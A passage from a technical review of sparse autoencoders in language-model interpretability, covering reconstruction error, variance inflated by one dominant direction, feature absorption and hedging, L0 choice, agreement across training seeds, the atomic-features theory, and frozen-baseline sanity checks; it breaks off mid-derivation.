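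*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. This supports the earlier explanation that linear error comes from features a general dictionary has no room for. Specialising removes some of those features from the error, but the dictionary then covers only one subject, and the nonlinear error remains.

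### Comparing SAE errors with random errors

The size of a reconstruction error does not determine how much it harms the model's performance. As Engels and colleagues recount, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. This was worrying because it suggested that SAEs tend to lose exactly the information the model needs.

The comparison depends on what "random" means. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A change in a random direction is spread over all of them, so much of it falls in directions that hardly affect the model. A fairer comparison uses changes that resemble the differences between real activations. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies in which the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two randomly chosen activations.

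*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) scaled SAE errors to different lengths and measured how the model's output changed. Short errors had little effect, but beyond a certain length the KL divergence rose steadily. For ordinary SAEs, the curve was close to that of a baseline that imitates the variation in real activations.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved one activation step by step towards another and looked for where the model's output changed sharply. The change came only slightly later when the target was the SAE's reconstruction of the second activation instead of the activation itself. The reconstruction had therefore lost only a little of what affects the model's output.

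These results make Gurnee's finding less alarming, at least for GPT-2. An SAE error seems to do about as much harm as a realistic change of the same length, though that harm can still be considerable.

### How one direction can inflate explained variance

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have extremely large values, called massive activations, at a few positions in the activation vector. Early MLP layers produce them, and they draw attention from other tokens. Because variance depends on squared values, these activations can account for most of the variance at a site. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten language models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

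An SAE can reconstruct this one direction almost perfectly and so explain most of the variance, whatever it does with the rest. Write w₁ for the share of the variance that lies along PC1, and call everything outside PC1 the content. Then:

```
FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content
```

If the error along PC1 is close to zero, the first term vanishes, and

```
FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)
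```

Suppose the total variance is 1,000, of which 970 lies along the first principal component (PC1). An SAE that reproduces PC1 perfectly but misses 10 of the remaining 30 has a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of only 1%, even though it misses a third of the variance outside PC1.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance, so the content error is about 890 times the reported figure. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the content unexplained. The table compares some of their SAEs, which all have 64 active latents.

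| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Delta loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Total FVU doesn't reliably predict delta loss, the increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in. The SAE for Qwen has by far the lowest total FVU and the one for Gemma the highest, but delta loss is larger in Qwen than in Gemma. Content FVU is less misleading but also unreliable. Pythia-6.9B has twice the delta loss of Qwen despite a smaller content error.

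PC1 also distorts measurements of which latents matter most. The usual method is to switch off one latent at a time in the spliced model and measure the rise in loss. But a TopK SAE can build PC1 from several latents that point only partly along it. Suppose the first coordinate is the component along PC1, and two latents have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). At a value of 50 each, they sum to (60, 0). Switching off the second leaves (30, 40), so the reconstruction loses half of PC1 and gains an error of 40 outside it. The second latent seems very important, but most of the damage comes from the first latent's 40, which is no longer cancelled.

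There are infinitely many such combinations, and each training run produces a different one. In the five models with the strongest effect, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. Delisle and Tan tried to change whether Pythia-1.4B gave the higher probability to "is" or "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. This never worked with the ordinary ranking, but it worked 32% of the time when they excluded latents even slightly aligned with PC1.

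The severity of the problem varies widely among published SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, content FVU is typically 2.1 times the total. In the first Gemma Scope and in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the two differ by only 2% to 5%, either because of how Google DeepMind and OpenAI scaled the activations or because PC1 is less dominant. A collection for Qwen models has a ratio of about 99, but this falls to about 1.03 without the extreme activations that its makers left out of training. Readers therefore need to know which tokens were included and how the activations were scaled to interpret a figure for explained variance. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remains at 99.7%.

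Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the PC1 component before training, have the SAE reconstruct the rest and add the component back. This needs one extra number per token. It reduced Qwen's content error by 34% and its delta loss by 44%, since the SAE no longer used latents for PC1. In the other models, content error fell by 1% to 5% and delta loss by 1% to 11%. The remedy makes the figures less misleading, but most of the content error remains, and the SAE no longer provides any information about PC1.

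### Training on the model's outputs

Ordinary training doesn't measure how the reconstruction affects the later layers. End-to-end training inserts the reconstruction into the model and penalises changes in the output. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which the loss is just the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction.

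Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, explains why end-to-end training takes so much computing. Each step needs an ordinary run, a spliced run and a backward pass to work out the corrections, which together take about four times the computing of a single run. The model must also run to its last layer, whereas collecting activations from the middle layer takes only half a run. Several SAEs cannot share the same runs, because each changes the later layers' inputs differently. Training six SAEs at the middle layer therefore takes 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times the computing needed to collect activations. End-to-end training also cannot use shuffled activations, because the later layers need whole texts in order.

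Karvonen instead trains an SAE in the ordinary way and switches to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

```
L = ½ × (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)
α = squared error / KL, recalculated for every batch
```

The factor α gives the squared error and the KL divergence equal weight, however different their scales are. The squared error is still needed because many different activations can lead to the same output. With KL divergence alone, the reconstruction can drift from the original activation while the predictions stay right.

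The short final stage reduced delta loss by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. If a team trained six SAEs on the same 5 billion stored activations, Karvonen's compute factors imply that the final stage would add about 24% to the computing for activations, while full end-to-end training would multiply it by 48.

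Other small repairs, such as adding a low-rank correction to the SAE's output or to the model's later weights, gave similar gains. Combining them brought little further improvement. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share an error that is easy to correct. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* adapts the language model to a trained SAE. This also lowers the loss, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the one researchers wanted to understand.

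A lower delta loss did not consistently give better latents. In Karvonen's tests on SAEBench, fine-tuned ReLU SAEs became better at detecting concepts with single latents and at separating related attributes, such as a city's country and its language, but worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier. An SAE may also learn to produce the right output by a route that the model does not use. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that end-to-end SAEs have a large squared error but a small KL divergence. Lengthening those errors barely changed the output up to a point, then shifted it abruptly. The errors seem to lie where they have little effect on GPT-2's output, which preserves its predictions but leaves more of the activation undescribed.

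### Carrying the error along

Researchers can also avoid the damage altogether by keeping the error as a separate term:

```
x = x̂ + e
```

Some researchers calculate the SAE's reconstruction error, e, in an ordinary run and add it back whenever they use the reconstruction. This leaves the model's output exactly the same, so if they then change one latent, any change in the output comes from that edit and not from the reconstruction error. MacMillan and Ouellette did this with their weather model, and Delisle and Tan did it in the "is" and "are" experiment.

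Adding the error e (the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction) back to the reconstruction makes experiments cleaner but provides no evidence that the SAE is faithful. The delta loss is then zero for any SAE, even one whose latents never fire, because e contains everything the SAE missed. Researchers must also either store the error, which takes up as much space as the activation, or run the model again to recompute it.

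The error can also contain part of the concept under study. Suppose an activation represents French with a strength of 1.0, of which a latent captures 0.8. Switching off the latent leaves 0.2 in the error, which may still affect the model's output. If the model continues to write in French, the experiment cannot show whether the latent was irrelevant or the remaining 0.2 was enough. This is a realistic concern because, according to Engels and colleagues' results, the linear part of the error probably contains features that the dictionary lacks. In circuit graphs, the errors appear as extra nodes with no description. Engels and colleagues could predict at most about 10% of one SAE's error from SAEs at neighbouring sites, so tracing the errors back to earlier latents explains little of them.

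Fine-tuning on outputs makes the error term matter less, and researchers can use the two remedies together. Neither ensures that edits to several latents have predictable effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of separate latents explain their combined effect, using six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B. Reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often the predicted direction of the combined effect was wrong, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks. A direct measure of how far the combined effects differ from the separate ones correlated more strongly with these wrong predictions, at 0.27 to 0.43.

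## Whether the latents are the model's own features

Splicing tests a reconstruction as a whole, so it cannot establish representational faithfulness, which is about whether the individual latents are the model's own features. Researchers have no list of the model's true features, so they study artificial data and simple concepts for which they know the right answer. They also check whether separate training runs find the same latents.

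### Many dictionaries fit the same activations

Suppose a model has a direction for each of three colours and three shapes, all at right angles, and every activation is the sum of one colour and one shape, each at strength 1. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and shape, can reconstruct every activation exactly with two active latents. With nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one active latent. For a blue square, the L1 penalty is 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with a "blue square" latent. Both dictionaries have zero error, so training with the sparsity penalty favours the combined latents, even though the model has no feature for blue squares. The same happens with the "French contract" latent.

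In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example to explain what they saw in real SAEs. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first one. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that latents are often not atomic, meaning they can be divided further. The result shows that the directions share components, but a model could still have its own Einstein feature that happens to lie close to its features for scientists and Germany.

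### Splitting and absorption

In a wider SAE, several more specific latents often replace a single latent, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, that became three latents in a wider SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested the Gemma Scope SAEs for splitting with a task that has known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. One SAE had separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best single latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, and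 1 is perfect.) This kind of splitting does little harm, since a person can find both latents and use them together.

Absorption is harder to notice. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for the word "short", so that the activation for "short" is (1, 1). Two accurate latents would each take the value 1. But if the "short" latent points along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with the value 1.41, and the "starts with S" latent can stay at 0. The error is zero either way, but the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The "starts with S" latent still fires on other words that start with S, so its list of strongest examples looks right.

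This happened in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. A latent that detects words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent, which responds to variants of "short", overlapped only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction but fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Switching off this second latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" part of the second latent's direction, switching it off had little effect.

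A word counts as absorbed if a simple classifier trained on the activations recognises its first letter, none of the SAE's latents for that letter activates, and one other latent, which overlaps with the letter's direction, has clearly the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the classifier gets right. Every SAE tested had some absorption, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate rose with width and with lower L0. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together or where the letter's general latent still activates, but only weakly.

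Absorption matters most when someone relies on a latent to catch every case. A latent for deception could look accurate on the examples that activate it most strongly and still miss a kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging, in which the latent for one feature tends to include part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trace this to the reconstruction error.

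In one of their cases, feature A occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with feature B on another 10%, and B never occurs alone. The SAE has a single latent. If the latent points exactly along A, in the direction (1, 0), it misses B on 10% of tokens, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it tilts to (0.96, 0.29), it reconstructs feature A slightly worse but recovers part of B, and the error falls to 0.07. A sparsity penalty doesn't correct this, because the tilted latent fires on the same tokens.

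If the features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative amount of feature B. In experiments with independent features, the latent was correct, but the decoder bias included B at its average strength.

To measure hedging in language models, researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and continued training for another 250 million. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now got its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that part. They compared the changes with those in a copy of the SAE trained on the same tokens without new latents, and subtracted the overlap expected from random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but still present at 65,536, the widest they tried.

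When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents, the new latent came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet.

### Mixing caused by the wrong L0

Too few active latents can cause the same kind of mixing even when the dictionary is wide enough. Suppose features A and B each have a latent, but the SAE can use only one per token. A occurs alone on 30% of tokens, B alone on 30%, and both together on 20%. With the correct directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both occur, for an average error of 0.20. If A's latent tilts toward B, to (0.89, 0.45), the error falls to 0.10. If the SAE could use two latents per token, the correct directions would give no error.

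When L0 is too low, an SAE whose latents mix features can reconstruct its input better than one with the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this in artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE with mixed latents had 2.73. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training does not settle on it, wherever it starts. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which would lead them to reject the correct dictionary here.

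Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. SAEs whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 did not fully recover. This supports Google DeepMind's choice to start its multi-layer dictionaries at a high L0 and lower it during training.

In real models the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap on average, since mixed latents share components. On artificial data the overlap was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap began to rise sharply below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also did best around that L0, across more than 100 tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they are too sparse.

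The figure of 200 is uncertain. For some SAEs the overlap hardly changes over a wide range of L0, and in the absorption experiments the best single latents for first letters came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 100. Those experiments used one simple concept and different SAEs, so the best L0 may depend on what the latents are used for.

A higher L0 also increases storage, since saved codes take up about three times as much space with 200 active latents as with 64. Finding a good L0 takes extra computing, because the overlap measure requires a series of SAEs trained at different settings.

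### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka training, which can save computing when a team needs several widths, is also the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. Its loss adds up the errors of all the nested dictionaries, so the first latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. In the "short" example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. The inner reconstruction has an error of 1 if that latent fires on "short" and 2 if it doesn't, so not firing still improves sparsity but now increases the reconstruction error.

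However, the inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are narrow SAEs. In an artificial example, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the ordinary SAE removed some of the specific features from the general latent's encoder weights, while a strongly nested one added some. The two errors roughly cancelled when the inner loss had a weight of 0.25.

They then trained nested SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Each level's weight was a fixed fraction of the next wider level's. A fraction of 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than either on splitting, classification from a few latents, and changing one attribute without affecting others. Absorption stayed low. Larger fractions did better at removing a misleading association from a classifier, a result they could not explain.

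The balance that suits one group of features may not suit another, so a single set of weights cannot remove both problems everywhere.

### How many latents recur

If training recovered a model's true features, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with the same tokens in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairs to make the average similarity as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner by encoder weights and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

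Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the same MLP in Pythia 160M but with different random seeds, shared 42% of their latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The nine SAEs together therefore contain over 100,000 latents that occur in only one run.

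Agreement fell as the SAEs became wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2 found over 90% agreement. Latents that appeared in more runs were usually easier to describe, but many of the others were clear too. For example, one latent that appeared in only one run fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A latent is therefore not necessarily meaningless if it is absent from other runs.

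Random initialisation can also affect comparisons between layers. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so dictionaries for neighbouring layers may look more alike than they would with independent seeds.

Groups of latents may be more reproducible than single ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that different runs can learn different directions that span the same subspace, meaning that their weighted sums cover the same set of vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The paper also reports that building SAEs from latents that recur across seeds did not have to reduce explained variance.

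Leask and colleagues ran another test by moving latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, using eight SAEs on GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they carried information that the narrower SAE lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already there, so they had to replace existing latents instead. Some of these replacements resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square". A wider SAE therefore adds missing features but also recombines features the narrower one already had. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a width that suits the task instead of looking for a correct one.

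### What the encoder assumes about geometry

All these comparisons assume that each feature is a single direction and is either absent or present to some positive degree. A quantity that can be positive or negative violates this assumption, and an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent it because SAE codes have no negative entries. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that such pairs are an obstacle to guaranteeing that separate runs find the same dictionary, because the theorems that give such guarantees require the directions to be far from parallel.

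Circular features are another exception. Earlier work cited by Leask and colleagues found that a group of GPT-2 latents traces out a circle for the days of the week. Seven latents, with one active at a time, could reconstruct the seven days exactly. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could too, with at most two active at a time. Neither dictionary has a latent for the circle itself. With a finer circle, such as the days of the year, a narrow SAE would have to divide it into arcs, and the activations may not determine where one arc ends and the next begins. Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds may divide such a circle differently.

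### The atomic-features theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that a fixed set of features can exist even though SAEs disagree. It assumes that every activation is a sum of directions from a true dictionary of M "atoms", with at most K active at once and none with a negative coefficient. The directions must also be distinct enough that no small combination of them nearly cancels out, which excludes the opposite pairs described above.

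Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active latents. The proof also requires every combination of K atoms to occur, in freely varying proportions. The blue square example doesn't meet this condition, because every strength is 1 and two colours never occur together. That is why nine latents could reconstruct it with only one active at a time instead of two. If an activation contained blue at 0.3 and square at 1.0, a single "blue square" latent could not reconstruct it. So whether the result applies to a real model depends on how freely the model's features vary.

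Their central result, the recovery principle, concerns SAEs that are too narrow for all the atoms. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active. An SAE of width m recovers the atom if

```
pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),   where T(m) = p₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + p_M
```

T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant that does not depend on the width. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE recovers more of the common atoms and keeps those it had already recovered. The proof assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible error, that the SAE uses the correct K, and that no atom always accompanies another. A separate theorem covers general and specific features that occur together.

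The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the SAE's width, so an SAE 32 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only 5.7 times as many. In the team's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

If the theory is right, many latents in a narrow SAE should recur in all wider ones, SAEs trained on different text should share latents, and wide enough SAEs should have latents for both general and specific features. Peng and colleagues tested these three predictions with TopK SAEs on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million vectors, with many repeats.

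**Recurrence across widths.** In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five wider SAEs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Matching latents by when they fired instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. At the larger widths, common latents were much more likely to recur than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

**Different training text.** The team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one with only datasets built from Wikipedia and one with none of them. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of SAEs. Principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, matched at a median of 1% and at most 15%, so similarity in the data does not fully explain the agreement between SAEs. But at least two fifths of the latents did not match, so the choice of text still has a large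 influence on the dictionary.

**General and specific features.** The team looked for latents that match word beginnings, places and groups of species. Average F1 scores at every level of generality were highest at the two largest widths. Some general latents disappeared at middle widths and returned at larger ones. This table shows how often the Gemini SAEs' latent for words starting with "a" fired on four groups of such words.

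| Width | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired instead on most of those words, and each included part of the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules and expect wider SAEs to separate them into atoms. They break down the mixtures by treating the widest SAE's latents as atoms, so their analysis cannot show that those latents are indivisible. The firing rates in the table do not depend on this assumption.

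The dip at middle widths disappeared when the narrower SAEs used 128 active latents, as the widest ones did. This is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that too low an L0 causes much of the damage. But with the same change, the share of 4,096-latent Gemini directions that recurred at every larger width fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. The sparsity that best preserves general latents therefore does not always give the most stable dictionary.

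### Whether the findings conflict

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs recover a greater number of stable features. The Gemini SAEs show how both can be true.

| Width | Matched with another seed | Matched in every wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

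As the SAE gets wider, the share of latents that recur with a new seed falls, but the number that recur grows 38-fold. Paulo and Belrose emphasise the share, while the theory predicts that the number will grow. The share here is 54.5%, not far from the 42% found for Pythia at the same width under a stricter test that also required encoder weights to match.

The disagreement is about the latents that don't recur across runs. If the theory is right, they are mixtures and poorly learned rare features, and wider SAEs with suitable sparsity and enough training should replace them with stable ones. The link between frequency and recurrence and the gain from longer training both support this. On Paulo and Belrose's view, many of these latents reflect one of several useful ways to divide up the activations. Some latents found in only one run have clear descriptions, which is consistent with that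 view but also with their being real features that the other runs missed. The theory would face a harder test at 131,072 latents, but Peng and colleagues did not train a second seed at that size.

It is also uncertain whether their results carry over to the activations inside a language model. An embedding describes a whole text and is the model's final output, whereas the residual stream also holds intermediate results for later layers to use. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the theory, also predicts that different embedding models share features. In the later tests, about 11,000 (8%) of the 131,072 latents for Gemini had a match among the latents for Nemotron at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 had one at a correlation of 0.5.

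Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the latents are the model's features. Absorption, hedging and mixing all reduce the training loss, so runs with different seeds may all learn the same wrong latent. Principal components are also fully reproducible on the same data, yet few researchers would consider them a model's features. Tests on labelled concepts can expose a shared mistake, as with the word "short", but only for concepts that someone has labelled.

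## Comparison with partly random dictionaries and untrained models

Researchers usually judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as explained variance or how well a few latents classify texts. In a null test, they compute the same score for a dictionary that could not have learned the model's features. If that dictionary scores as well as a trained SAE, the score is no evidence that the SAE learned those features.

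A tie between a trained SAE and a partly random dictionary would not prove that the SAE learned nothing, because the score may not be sensitive enough to detect what it learned. A tie would also be inconclusive if the partly random dictionary could itself learn.

### Synthetic activations with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, where they could count the recovered features directly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the number of features and the sparsity of the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

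In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature occurred in about one of every 16 activations and the rarest in one of every 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
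| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

When the features had unequal frequencies, the three weaker SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but missed more than 90% of the features. Almost all the features they found were among the most common, as expected from the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues.

TopK's result shows that the features were recoverable. BatchTopK is almost the same method, so the gap between 99.9% and 0.1% probably comes from how training proceeds, not from a general limit of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artefact of the simple setting, because partly random versions of TopK scored close to the trained one on a real model. But they based this comparison on the same scores they consider uninformative.

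The artificial data also has unusually heavy interference. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 give each absent feature a reading of around ±0.45. About 40 absent features would read higher than 1, even if the encoder used the true directions. Only about five would do so with 160 of 73,728 random features active in 2,304 dimensions, as in the experiments on Gemma 2 2B below. The experiment shows that high explained variance can occur with poor recovery, but the 9% is not an estimate for real models.

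In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at once. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when the more general feature above it is active, and some features are correlated. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are true features.

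No SAE architecture recovered all the features. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not capture.

SAEs that encode by matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance and recovered the features even less well. The matching pursuit encoder apparently exploits accidental overlaps between directions. This supports Bricken and colleagues' caution about powerful encoders, though O'Neill and colleagues thought that caution excessive.

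Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on the same benchmark. TopK again came first, but Matryoshka came last. The two groups measured recovery differently and used different training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw many dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs at low L0. A recovery percentage is therefore more a result of a particular training run and dataset than a property of an architecture.

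### Frozen baselines on real models

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. They compared them with three baselines in which part of the SAE stays at or near its random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and fixed, while the encoder trains freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights are random and fixed, while training sets the thresholds and the decoder.
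- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine with its random start must stay at or above 0.8. The encoder trains freely.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of classifiers that use the best one or five latents, where guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, a researcher replaces some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" to change the country the model names without changing the language. The editing score averages success at changing one attribute and at preserving the others.

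| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares baselines with trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90), probing (0.69 vs. 0.72) and editing (0.73 vs. 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline comes that close to the trained autoencoders on all three measures.

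The fully trained SAEs were usually better. Across all models and baselines, their advantage was statistically significant in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the scores are equal, because there were only three random seeds per SAE.

Some of the ties in editing are also weak evidence that the baselines match trained SAEs. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of complete failure at changing the chosen attribute and complete success at preserving the others. The trained SAEs were probably not editing anything at that layer.

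### What the baselines could still learn

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026) confirmed this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents while leaving the encoder weights unchanged. Both scores stayed the same.

A frozen or soft-frozen decoder is therefore a poor null test for probing accuracy and interpretability, because both scores measure the encoder, which trained freely. Freezing the encoder is a better test, and it lowered both scores. Probing accuracy with five latents was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

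The soft-frozen baseline matched the trained SAE on editing, which does involve the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline could not have learned the model's features. They calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a direction that matches the feature exactly, but not one that points partly towards it.

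Write u for a latent's random start. A direction at the limit has the form

```
d = 0.8 × u + 0.6 × v
```

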